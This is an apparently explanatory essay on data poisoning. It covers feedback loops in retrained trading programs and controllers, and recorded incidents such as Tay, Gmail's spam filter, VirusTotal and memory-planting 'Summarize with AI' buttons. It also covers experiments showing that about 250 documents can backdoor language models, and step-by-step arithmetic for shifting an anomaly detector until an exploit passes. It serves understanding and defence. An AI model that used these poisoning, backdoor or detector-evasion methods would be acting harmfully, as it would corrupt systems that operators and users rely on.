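# Data poisoning of learning systems and instability in automated trading and control

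## How a learning system can be led astray by data it helps to create

A learning system is a program that its developers fit to examples instead of writing every rule themselves. Spam filters, credit scores, many share-trading programs and some industrial controllers work this way. Operators often let such systems keep learning while in use, from data that other people can add to. This exposes the systems to data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the data so that a system learns the wrong thing. Another problem arises when a system's own actions affect the data it learns from next. A trading program moves the prices it will later learn from, and a controller heats the tank whose temperature it will later record. If the system learns an error, its actions may then produce data that seem to confirm the error.

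Financial regulators have begun to treat this combination as a distinct risk. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, argued in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that in fast, closely connected markets a single targeted attack on data can set off cascading effects within seconds. The same study reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, so the argument applies partly to current systems and partly to systems that firms may yet build.

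### Learning, retraining and the training window

A very simple price predictor forecasts the next minute's price change as a multiple, w, of the last minute's change, and w is all it has to learn. Training tries values of w on past data and keeps the one that would have made the smallest errors, usually measured by the average squared error. The result is positive if rises tended to follow rises, and near zero if the data show no pattern. Larger models have thousands or millions of such adjustable numbers, called parameters, but the data still determine their values and therefore how the model behaves. The procedure does not test whether the pattern in the data is genuine.

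Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data. Some operators replace the whole model on a schedule, such as every night or every month. Others use online learning, which updates the system with each new data point or batch while it runs. Both approaches are used because conditions change. Pumps wear, pipes clog and sensors drift, so a model of a machine gradually becomes less accurate. Markets change faster because traders alter their strategies in response to one another. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in market conditions unlike those in their training data, such as a different level of volatility. Specialists call this kind of change concept drift, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, describes retraining on the latest data as perhaps the most straightforward response.

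The operator then has to choose the length of the training window, which is the stretch of recent data the system learns from. A shorter window reflects current conditions better but supplies less data. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) reports that methods that keep a sliding window of the most recent records perform better when changes are sudden.

The length of the window also affects how much influence an attacker has. Suppose a system receives 1,000 records a day, and 300 of one day's records are false. They make up 1% of the data in a 30-day window and 10% in a three-day window. The shorter window gives the false records ten times the weight but drops them after three days. The damage may outlast them, depending on what the system did in the meantime and whether those actions left similar patterns in the new data.

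### A trading program and a controller

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the point halfway between them is the mid-price. Suppose the book holds 100 shares for sale at 10.01, another 200 at 10.02 and 5,000 at 10.03. A program that buys 300 shares at once uses up the two lowest offers and raises the ask from 10.01 to 10.03. If 5,000 shares had been for sale at 10.01, the same purchase would have left the ask unchanged. The second book has more liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far.

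Trading programs read this book, along with past prices and often news or social media text. The Bank of England describes many strategies as resting on a model that predicts the price, with further layers for risk limits and time horizon. The AFM found in *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* that at four large Dutch firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for liquid, standardised instruments relied on machine learning. The models predict an instrument's value continuously, and the algorithms change or cancel orders accordingly. The four firms, studied in 2022, all trade at high frequency, so the figure does not describe the whole market.

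A model can predict continuously without learning continuously. It can issue a forecast every millisecond from parameters that its owner last refitted a month ago, and poisoned data can affect it only at the next refit. Human control also varies. The Bank of England found that trading firms that use neural networks run them largely as rules-based systems with a person in the loop. Across UK financial services, firms in its survey described 55% of their uses of AI as involving some autonomous decision-making and only 2% as fully autonomous.

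A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands that keep the system near a target. For example, the controller of a heated tank compares the measured temperature with the desired one and opens or closes a steam valve to shrink the gap. Most such rules are fixed, but a learning controller also uses its own records to estimate how strongly the tank responds to the valve, and adjusts its commands accordingly. Its data come from sensors on the plant's own network, so they are harder for an outsider to influence than data from a public order book or web forum. But it depends on data just as other learning systems do. If the records understate the tank's response, the controller opens the valve too far and the tank overshoots its target temperature.

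### Feedback and loop gain

Both settings contain a feedback loop, in which a system's actions change the data it receives next. The danger depends largely on the loop gain, the factor by which each pass around the loop multiplies a disturbance.

In an invented example, trading programs respond to each price move with a further move in the same direction, g times as large. An outside event raises the price by 0.1%. If g is 0.8, the programs add 0.08%, then 0.064%, then 0.051%, and the additions shrink towards zero. The total rise is 0.1% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5%. If g is 1.05, the programs add 0.105%, then 0.110%, and each addition is larger than the one before. After 50 rounds, counting the initial shock as the first, the price has risen by about 21%, and it would keep rising without limit. In a real market, the rise would end when buyers ran out of money, other traders bet on a reversal, or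 the exchange stopped trading.

Shocks of 0.1% occur in markets all day, so poisoned data only has to raise the learned g from 0.8 to 1.05 for an ordinary shock to start a runaway move. If the programs in the example use the simple predictor, g equals w times the amount they buy for each unit of predicted rise times the distance the price moves for each unit bought. False records that raise w by about 31% therefore raise g from 0.8 to 1.05. A loss of liquidity that makes each purchase move the price 31% further has the same effect without an attacker. Moves also grow much larger before g reaches 1. At g = 0.95, the same 0.1% shock produces a total move of 2%, four times the original 0.5%.

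Loop gain can also be negative. A temperature controller acts to reduce each deviation, so a correction that is too strong sends the temperature past the target, and the next correction sends it back. If the magnitude of the gain is greater than 1, the swings grow.

So far g has stayed fixed while the disturbance went round the loop. Retraining adds a second, slower loop, in which the system's actions shape the records it next learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this slower loop its standard mathematical treatment. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. It also mentions stock prices, where predictions determine trading and therefore prices. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a repeating cycle in which an operator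 fits the model and the data shift once the model is in use.

An example in Perdomo and colleagues has the same algebra as the imaginary market. A coin has a natural tilt μ away from even odds, and it tilts further by ε times the tilt the model currently predicts. Each retraining therefore turns the old estimate θ into μ + εθ, and the estimates settle at μ ÷ (1 − ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the model ends up predicting a tilt of 0.25. Its forecasts then match the outcomes, because the coin now tilts by 0.25. Checking accuracy alone therefore cannot reveal how much of a pattern the model itself has produced.

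Their main theorem covers a wide class of models. It uses three quantities: ε, now the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters; β, which limits how abruptly the slope of the error measure can change; and γ, the least curvature of that measure, which indicates how sharply error rises away from the best fit. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges on a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle. In the simplest failure, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

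Strong feedback can make retraining fail, but *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can still converge if the outcomes contain even a small component that the model does not influence. This requires suitable normalisation or regularisation (adjustments that keep the parameters from growing without limit). For a share price, the company's actual earnings might be such a component. However, none of these theorems gives the size of the gain in a particular market or plant.

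Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated a quantity related to loop gain in markets. This is the branching ratio n, the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. One outside event leads on average to n + n² + n³ + …, or n ÷ (1 − n), further changes, which is four when n is 0.8. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, they found n near 0.3 in 1998–2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, with a peak of 0.95 in the flash crash of May 2010. Because n counts changes in the mid-price regardless of size or direction, a value of 0.8 does not mean that each move causes another 80% as large.

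Other researchers dispute the trend. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports work that found the ratio for the same futures constant over the decade and very close to 1, and *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) supports a value of 1 with a different estimator. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) also finds values close to 1 in electricity trading, in both calm and stressed periods. These values may mean that markets are always close to instability. But if a market can stay near 1 for ten years and still function on most days, a high branching ratio alone is poor evidence of imminent collapse.

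### The argument as four claims

The case for alarm about poisoned systems that act on their own data joins four claims:

1. Access: an outsider, meaning a malicious third party who can add data to a stream the system reads but has no access to the system itself, can get corrupted data into what the system learns from.
2. Leverage: a small amount of corrupted data changes what the system learns by enough to matter, and in a direction that does harm.
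3. Amplification: the loop between action and data enlarges the resulting error instead of damping it.
4. Failure of safeguards: monitoring, limits and human intervention come too late to prevent serious damage.

All four conditions must hold in the same system. A web forum open to anyone, a laboratory model that a few false records ruin and a market crash that nobody planned are separate cases, so together they don't show that a market has been poisoned. But an attacker can look for the one system that meets all four conditions, so a low average risk across many systems does little to show that none of them is vulnerable.

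The best evidence that outsiders have access to training data would be a recorded case in which their data entered a working system's training window and changed its later behaviour. Short of that, a researcher could show that outsiders can write to a data stream and that an operator trains on it. Official warnings are weaker evidence. The Bank of England, for example, lists the manipulation of training data as a potential avenue of attack but reports no incident. A false headline that makes a program err for a minute does not establish access either, unless the headline stays in the data and alters what the program learns. The claim would be weaker if operators were shown to train only on records that are hard to fake, such as completed trades or authenticated sensor readings, or to reliably remove false records first.

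Experimenters can measure leverage by corrupting 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data and recording the damage. The results apply in practice to the extent that the models, the data and the attacker's knowledge resemble real ones. In the imaginary market, the claim of leverage depends on what share of false records would raise w by 31%. If it takes a third of the window, the claim is doubtful. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that small injections in successive rounds can accumulate when each round of training builds on the last, so the total effort may be large even if the share per round is low.

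A crash alone does not prove amplification, since a hundred programs that sell on the same bad news look much like a hundred programs that sell because the others did. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) tries to separate the two using the pattern of volatility before and after a jump, and concludes that small, seemingly unimportant fluctuations can grow into large moves. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) lists liquidity, leverage (trading with borrowed money) and herding among the conditions that turn small disturbances into large ones, and these can affect the gain without any learning. Evidence that learning drives the amplification would be a case, or a realistic simulation, in which a change in learned parameters pushed the gain past 1. It would count against the claim if gains stayed well below 1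 under stress, or if other traders reliably bet against the error.

Whether safeguards fail depends on whether the damage happens faster than they can act. In the imaginary market with g = 1.05, a rule that halts trading after a 5% move would take effect in round 26. If a round lasts one second, the halt comes within half a minute, before most people could have understood what was happening, but if a round lasts an hour, an operator has a full day. Cases where the damage was complete before any working safeguard acted would support the claim that safeguards fail, and cases where a limit or a person stopped the loss early would weaken it. Corrupted records may have to sit in the window for days or weeks before retraining changes the system's behaviour, which gives monitoring time to find them even where the collapse itself would take seconds.

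## What counts as data poisoning and what does not

The claim of access is that outsiders can corrupt what a system learns from, but people also use the word "poisoning" for many other things. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) currently uses for attacks on learning systems. It defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attack happens during training, but the harm usually appears only once the model is in use.

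This wording covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. To find out whether an attack worked, a researcher can remove the false records, train again and compare the two models. For the simple price predictor described earlier, that means comparing two values of w. If they match, the false records got into the training data but did not change the model. Researchers can run this test because they planted the false records themselves. An operator who suspects poisoning usually doesn't know which records to remove, so real incidents can rarely be settled this way.

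### Attacks and accidents that resemble poisoning

An evasion attack deceives a trained model with an altered input, without changing the model's parameters. In a case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud, according to US federal prosecutors. The wigs affected only the checks he wore them for, and the model stayed the same for later applicants.

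Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text, so a sentence in a web page or email can work as a command. Vassilev and colleagues call the attack indirect prompt injection when a third party plants the sentence in something the model will read. Prompt injection also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its effect normally ends when the injected text is no longer in the model's input.

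Model poisoning changes a model's parameters directly rather than through its training data. A supplier might ship a model with a built-in fault. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in parameter changes instead of raw data, one of them might send harmful changes. Zeng and colleagues list attacks of this sort on jointly trained credit and fraud models. These attacks require access that outsiders don't have, so even effective ones are not evidence that outsiders can poison a system.

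Market manipulation means deceiving other traders or distorting prices, whether or not anyone in the market uses a learning system. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give people or programs a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing becomes data poisoning only when a system learns from the resulting market data.

Some bad data is accidental, such as a price typed with a misplaced decimal point or readings from a worn sensor. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures without an adversary out of their scope. The fitting procedure processes accidental and planted errors the same way, so an accident can still be good evidence of leverage or amplification, though not of access. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker, unlike a worn sensor, may change the errors to get past a new check.

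### What attackers aim for

The crudest aim is to make a model bad at everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it can leave the system unusable. They describe an early example from 2008, in which Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by sending it spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, and so came to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked more genuine mail. A user who keeps losing real messages has good reason to switch the filter off.

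Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. The attacker might want a lender's model to approve one applicant, or everyone who shares some set of features. Overall accuracy hardly changes, so the usual performance figures are a poor way to detect the attack.

A backdoor is a targeted error that occurs only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first published attack of this kind, BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017), the researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Other researchers have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker has to act twice, once to plant the association during training and again to present the trigger. In a public market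 the same person can do both, since a trader who can place a pattern of orders today can usually place it again next month.

These categories overlap. Some industrial plants use learning systems to detect cyberattacks, and operators often retrain them on operating data. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as availability poisoning, although the attacker wants the detector to miss specific attacks.

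### What attackers can change

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, borrow two terms from file systems to describe an attacker's power. An attacker with "write" permission can change existing records, while one with "append" permission can only add new ones. Outsiders mostly have append permission. They can email a company or place an order on an exchange, but they can't edit past emails or trades.

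In some cases, an attacker may be able to alter existing training data without access to the developer's computers. Developers of large language models collect text from all over the web, and some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The next section covers how many documents such an attack needs.

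Many systems learn from labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". An attacker who controls the labels can flip them, and a handful of flipped examples can teach the model one wrong answer. Without that control, the attacker must use clean-label poisoning, which means supplying misleading examples that somebody else labels honestly. Malware classifiers, for instance, often learn from shared databases where anyone can upload a file and antivirus tools supply the label.

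Similarly, the label for a price-forecasting model is the price a minute or a day later, and an outsider can change it only by moving the market, which costs money. Other inputs, such as the size of standing orders, are cheaper to fake. Zeng and colleagues draw a related distinction in their survey of financial AI between attacks on labels, attacks on features (the measured inputs), and the insertion of whole false examples.

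Systems that learn by trial and error depend on rewards instead of labels. Companies tune language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a malicious rater could use those ratings to plant a word that switches off a model's safety restrictions. Similarly, a rival could repeatedly lose on purpose to a trading program that learns from its own profits, to teach it a habit the rival could exploit later.

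An attack also depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its training data, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. White-box experiments show the worst case, so their results can overstate what an ordinary outsider could do. Kloft and Laskov defend the white-box assumption in network security, because an attacker who watches the same traffic as the detector has roughly the same data. Their argument applies only partly to markets, because many traders can see the order book, but outsiders can't see a firm's choice of inputs or its record of its own trades.

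### Four boundary cases

Suppose a trader places a buy order for 20,000 shares just below the current price, with no intention of buying. A program with fixed parameters treats the order as a sign of demand, predicts a rise and buys. The trader sells to it at the higher price and cancels the order. This is spoofing, and it is also an evasion attack on the program. It isn't poisoning, because the order doesn't change how the program responds to later orders.

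That evening the firm adds the day's records to its training window and refits the model. The records now include a large buy order followed by a rise in price, which the program's own purchases partly caused. The refitted model may give more weight to large buy orders than before, which would make the trick work better the next day. The false order has now poisoned the training data. Whether the trader meant to poison the model hardly matters for the question of access, because the trader put deliberately false data into a stream and a system learned from it. A stricter definition of data poisoning could cover only cases where the trader knew about the retraining.

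But the refit can also help the firm. If the window contains many spoofed orders and the price falls that followed their cancellation, the model may learn to give less weight to large orders just below the price. The records are accurate, because the orders did appear and the prices did move. They mislead the model only if the pattern it learns from them later fails to hold. So a spoofed order in the training set doesn't prove that the model learned something false. The experiments on trading programs described later examine how far such orders sway models in practice.

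The third case is a trading agent built on a language model, which reads the news and places orders but never updates its parameters. Someone publishes a fake news story about a bankruptcy, and the agent sells. If the story is merely untrue, the attack deceives the agent at the point of use and belongs with evasion. If the story contains a hidden line telling the agent to sell everything, the attack is indirect prompt injection. Neither is data poisoning unless the firm later trains on the story, because until then the agent has learned nothing from it.

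False entries in an agent's memory are the hardest case to classify. Many AI assistants save notes between conversations and later read them back as part of their input. An outsider who inserts a false note can change the assistant's behaviour for weeks without changing its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which false documents are placed in a database that a language model consults. They call it "knowledge base poisoning" but classify it as indirect prompt injection. That classification seems right for memory too, if learning means fitting parameters to data. An operator can also delete a false note in seconds, whereas removing the effect of a false training record generally means retraining the model. But a false note, like poisoned training data, is dangerous in a feedback loop because the error is still there the next time the agent acts. If the agent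 also takes notes on the results of its own trades, it could base further notes on the false one.

### When today's input becomes tomorrow's training data

A spoofed order that misleads a trading model during the day becomes data poisoning if the model is retrained on it overnight, even though the order itself is the same. In a system that learns online, a single input can both mislead the current decision and corrupt what the model learns.

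Kloft and Laskov analyse a detector that guards a server against unusual traffic. It represents each message as a point in space, keeps a running average of normal messages, and flags any new point more than a distance r from that average. In one version of the detector, every new point x moves the average c to c + (x − c)/n, where n is the size of the detector's memory. Suppose an attacker wants to send a harmful message that lies 3r from the average, which the detector would flag. The attacker first sends a message exactly r from the average, in the direction of the harmful one. The detector accepts it as normal, and the average moves by r/n towards the harmful message, so the next message can lie slightly further out. With n = 100, the average has moved by 2r after 200 such messages, and the detector now accepts the harmful message without any disguise because it lies within the permitted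 distance.

Each of those 200 messages had to pass the detector, as an input in an evasion attack does, and each also corrupted what the detector learned, because it learned only from messages it accepted. The example assumes that no genuine traffic arrives between them. Genuine messages would pull the average back, and Kloft and Laskov prove that if the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic, the average can move only a limited distance.

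The line between poisoning and other deceptive inputs is therefore sharper when a system retrains less often. A monthly refit leaves time to remove a deceptive input before the model trains on it, but a system that updates after every record has to screen each one on arrival, often with the same model the attacker is trying to shift.

Writers also use the word "poisoning" loosely. Microsoft (2026) named one recent technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", while The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* described the same finding as a new method of prompt injection. Microsoft itself classifies the technique as both. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that is still updated, mentions poisoned training data as a way for intruders to keep a foothold in a system, which describes the purpose of the poison rather than how it works. A headline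 about a poisoned AI system may therefore refer to altered training data, altered parameters or a misleading web page, and only altered training data bears directly on the claim of access.

### Recorded attempts by outsiders

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. But they list three incidents, involving a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware classification service. They report that in each case the attackers struck after the system's release and relied on it continuing to learn. Continued learning makes poisoning much easier, because the operator already adds strangers' data to the training set.

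Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than 24 hours, after users had steered it into posting offensive messages. The attackers acted only through conversation with Tay, which anyone on Twitter could join. Vassilev and colleagues state that Tay updated in real time from its exchanges with users. By their account, the case meets the test for access, because outsiders supplied data, the system learned from it and its behaviour changed. But they report no measurement of what Tay had learned. Some of the offensive posts could have come from Tay simply repeating users' words, which would look much the same from outside.

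The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter were much larger. Attackers sent millions of emails in several efforts to change what the filter classified as spam, so that later malicious messages would get through. They could almost certainly reach the training data, because Google continuously updated the filter on newly received mail and a mail service has to accept messages from strangers. It is much less clear whether the emails changed the filter's behavior. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attempts but don't say how far the filter shifted or how much malicious mail got through as a result.

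The third incident involved VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files and security companies get samples. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI failures, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples had identical compile times, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code, to turn one file into many mutants, some of which wouldn't run.

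The uploader therefore changed a shared pool of samples. *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early write-up credited to Christiaan Beek and McAfee's research team, also reports that several security vendors began to classify the files as the ransomware family, although most of them did not work, and that the mutants poisoned the dataset behind the vendors' models. The classifications don't establish the poisoning. AVID records that the samples were equivalent when compared by the text strings inside them, so an existing classifier that looks for those strings would have flagged the mutants without any retraining. To show that a model had learned something wrong, the researchers would have had to compare its verdicts on other files before and after the upload, and neither account describes such a comparison. The incident is good evidence that an outsider can fill a data source that security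 companies rely on, but only weak evidence that any model changed.

The most recent case involves memory instead of training. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant lasting recommendations in the assistants' memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A click opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarize the page and then remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for information on cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts inserted whole paragraphs of advertising copy. All the senders were real businesses, not criminals. Some may have needed little technical skill, because they could make such buttons with free software, which its promoters advertised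 as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

If an attempt succeeded, it changed a note in one user's assistant. Nobody retrained a model, so the model learned nothing by the definition used here, and other users of the same assistant were unaffected. Microsoft used an invented website to show how an assistant could come to store such a note, but it did not measure how often the real attempts succeeded or how much they altered later advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The finding does show that the motive can be ordinary, since these companies wanted customers and targeted a lasting store of data as soon as it looked useful to them.

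Microsoft also points out that the damage could spread, because many of the websites had comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there, which would let them exploit the note the company planted.

All four systems were designed to take input from strangers, and sending it cost almost nothing. A trading program that reads public forums is just as exposed if its owner trains it on what it reads. False orders are harder to use this way, because another trader may accept one before the sender can cancel it, and the sender then owns the shares. Sensor readings inside a plant are even harder for an outsider to reach.

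## How much corrupted data is enough

Someone who can add records to a system's training data still has to add enough of them. In recent experiments, one kind of attack on large language models needed a roughly fixed number of documents, however much clean text surrounded them. Researchers used to state the requirement as a percentage, which made attacks on these models look impractical, because even 0.1% of a model's training text is more than most attackers could hope to place. The requirement is different again for systems that keep learning, because clean data keep arriving and old data drop out.

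### Backdoors in language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest models therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and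 number of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned this backdoor would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

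The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well in the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% in the largest's. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

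A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't show the model the right response and adding more of it does little to weaken the association. Smaller experiments by the same team fit this explanation. They trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger. Poisoning between 0.1% and 5% of the data gave similar results after the same number of poisoned examples. The backdoor faded only slowly when the team continued training on clean text alone. It almost disappeared when they trained the model on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, which directly contradicted the planted behavior.

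The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. For the same language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, pushing the attack success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the parameters, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An operator who makes a system adapt faster may therefore also increase the effect of each false record.

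There are several reasons to be cautious about the figure of 250 documents. Producing gibberish after a trigger is easy to learn and of limited use to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether subtler behaviour would take more documents. Their largest model is small by current commercial standards. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic safety training. In the earlier studies they review, some backdoors persisted through later training and others mostly disappeared.

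An attacker could probably place 250 poisoned documents without much difficulty. One estimate is that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. But a backdoor has no effect until someone presents the trigger. Making a market or a machine unstable in ordinary conditions is probably harder, because the attacker has to change how the system responds to ordinary inputs, and the clean data contain many examples of the correct response to those.

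### Shifting the price predictor

The simple price predictor shows how much those contrary examples help. If every price change is one tick up or down, the fitted value of w is the share of moves that continued in the same direction minus the share that reversed. For example, w is 0.04 if 52% continued and 48% reversed. In the imaginary market, a rise in w of about 31%, here from 0.04 to 0.0525, was enough to start a runaway.

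An attacker adds false records in which every move continued. If these records make up a share v of the window, w rises to (1 − v)w + v. Raising w from 0.04 to 0.0525 therefore takes v = (0.0525 − 0.04) ÷ (1 − 0.04), or 1.3%, which is 132 false records among 10,000 genuine ones. If 70% of genuine moves had continued, w would be 0.4, and the same proportional rise would take 21% of the window. Weak patterns are easier to distort because the genuine records nearly cancel out, so a few extra records on one side make a large relative difference. Short-term price patterns tend to be weak because traders soon exploit strong ones until they disappear. However, each of the 132 false records is a real price move that someone had to cause, so the attack could be expensive even though the share is small.

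Changing existing records is more efficient than adding new ones. An attacker who could flip labels, turning recorded reversals into continuations, would need to flip only 63 of the 10,000, because each flip removes a record from one side and adds it to the other. The choice of records matters, however. Flipping a random share v of the labels multiplies w by 1 − 2v, which would calm this market by weakening the predictor's response and lowering the loop gain. In the heated tank, by contrast, underestimating the response is dangerous because it makes the controller overcorrect.

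If records can be of any size, the attacker needs only one. The usual fitting method weights each record by the square of the earlier price move, so a single record in which a move of 11.5 ticks was followed by another of 11.5 ticks has as much effect as the 132 ordinary ones. Most analyses therefore assume that the learner rejects or shrinks extreme records. Certified defences, which have a proven limit on the damage, also rely on such bounds.

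### A running average with a long or a short memory

The detector that Kloft and Laskov analyse has a built-in limit of this kind, because it learns only from messages within a distance r of its running average. The attacker's best strategy is to place each false message exactly r from the current average, in the direction of the harmful message. How far this moves the average depends on how much past data the detector retains.

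Suppose first that it remembers everything, starting with n honest messages. The first false message shifts the average by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on, because each new message is a smaller share of the total. After i false messages, the average has moved by r times the sum 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i). This sum is never more than ln(1 + i/n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the logarithm equal to D and solving for i gives about n(e^D − 1) messages for a shift of D radii, where e is about 2.718, so the number of messages needed grows exponentially with the distance.

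If the detector's memory instead has a fixed size n, as in the earlier example, each false message moves the average by r/n, so a shift of D radii takes only nD messages. For n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

| Shift of the average | False messages needed, everything remembered | False messages needed, memory of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
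| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

A detector with a perfect memory is therefore much harder to move far, but it adapts more and more slowly to genuine change, which defeats the purpose of learning online. A larger fixed memory is a compromise. Doubling the memory size n doubles the attacker's work and roughly doubles the time the detector takes to follow a genuine shift in the traffic.

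Choosing more carefully which messages to discard does not solve the problem. Kloft and Laskov tried a detector that discards whichever stored message most resembles the new one, to keep the stored set as varied as possible. In simulations, the average still moved in proportion to the number of false messages, and it moved faster when each message had more measured features. They then attacked a version that stored 250 messages, using recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of real exploit. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the stored messages, or about 88, to get the exploit accepted.

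### When honest data pull the average back

These figures all assume that the attacker supplies every message, but in practice honest messages arrive too. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the messages and the average has already moved D radii. Each false message pushes it another 1/n of a radius. Honest messages are scattered around the original centre, so each one pulls the average back by D/n of a radius in expectation. The two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the shift levels off at D = v/(1 − v).

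With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can hold the average only about 0.05 radii from its starting point, however long the attack lasts. With 20% the limit is 0.25 radii, and with 50% it is one radius. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the memory, though the average reaches it sooner when the memory is smaller. A cap on the attacker's share therefore gives a stronger guarantee than the exponential growth in attack effort shown in the table.

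How well such a ceiling protects a system depends on how far the harmful input lies from what the detector accepts. In a second test on web traffic, Kloft and Laskov disguised the exploits to resemble ordinary requests, which put them only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary. The formula implies that an attacker would need to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. It was accurate for one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, where a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Thresholds this low protect a busy website much better than a quiet one, where a single attacker could easily send a sixth of the requests.

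The ceiling depends on the detector continuing to learn from all the honest messages. But as the attacker moves the average, some honest messages fall outside the permitted distance. The detector rejects them as abnormal, so they no longer pull the average back. The attacker can then push it further, which causes more rejections. This feedback loop forms within the learning process, before the system has taken any action in the outside world.

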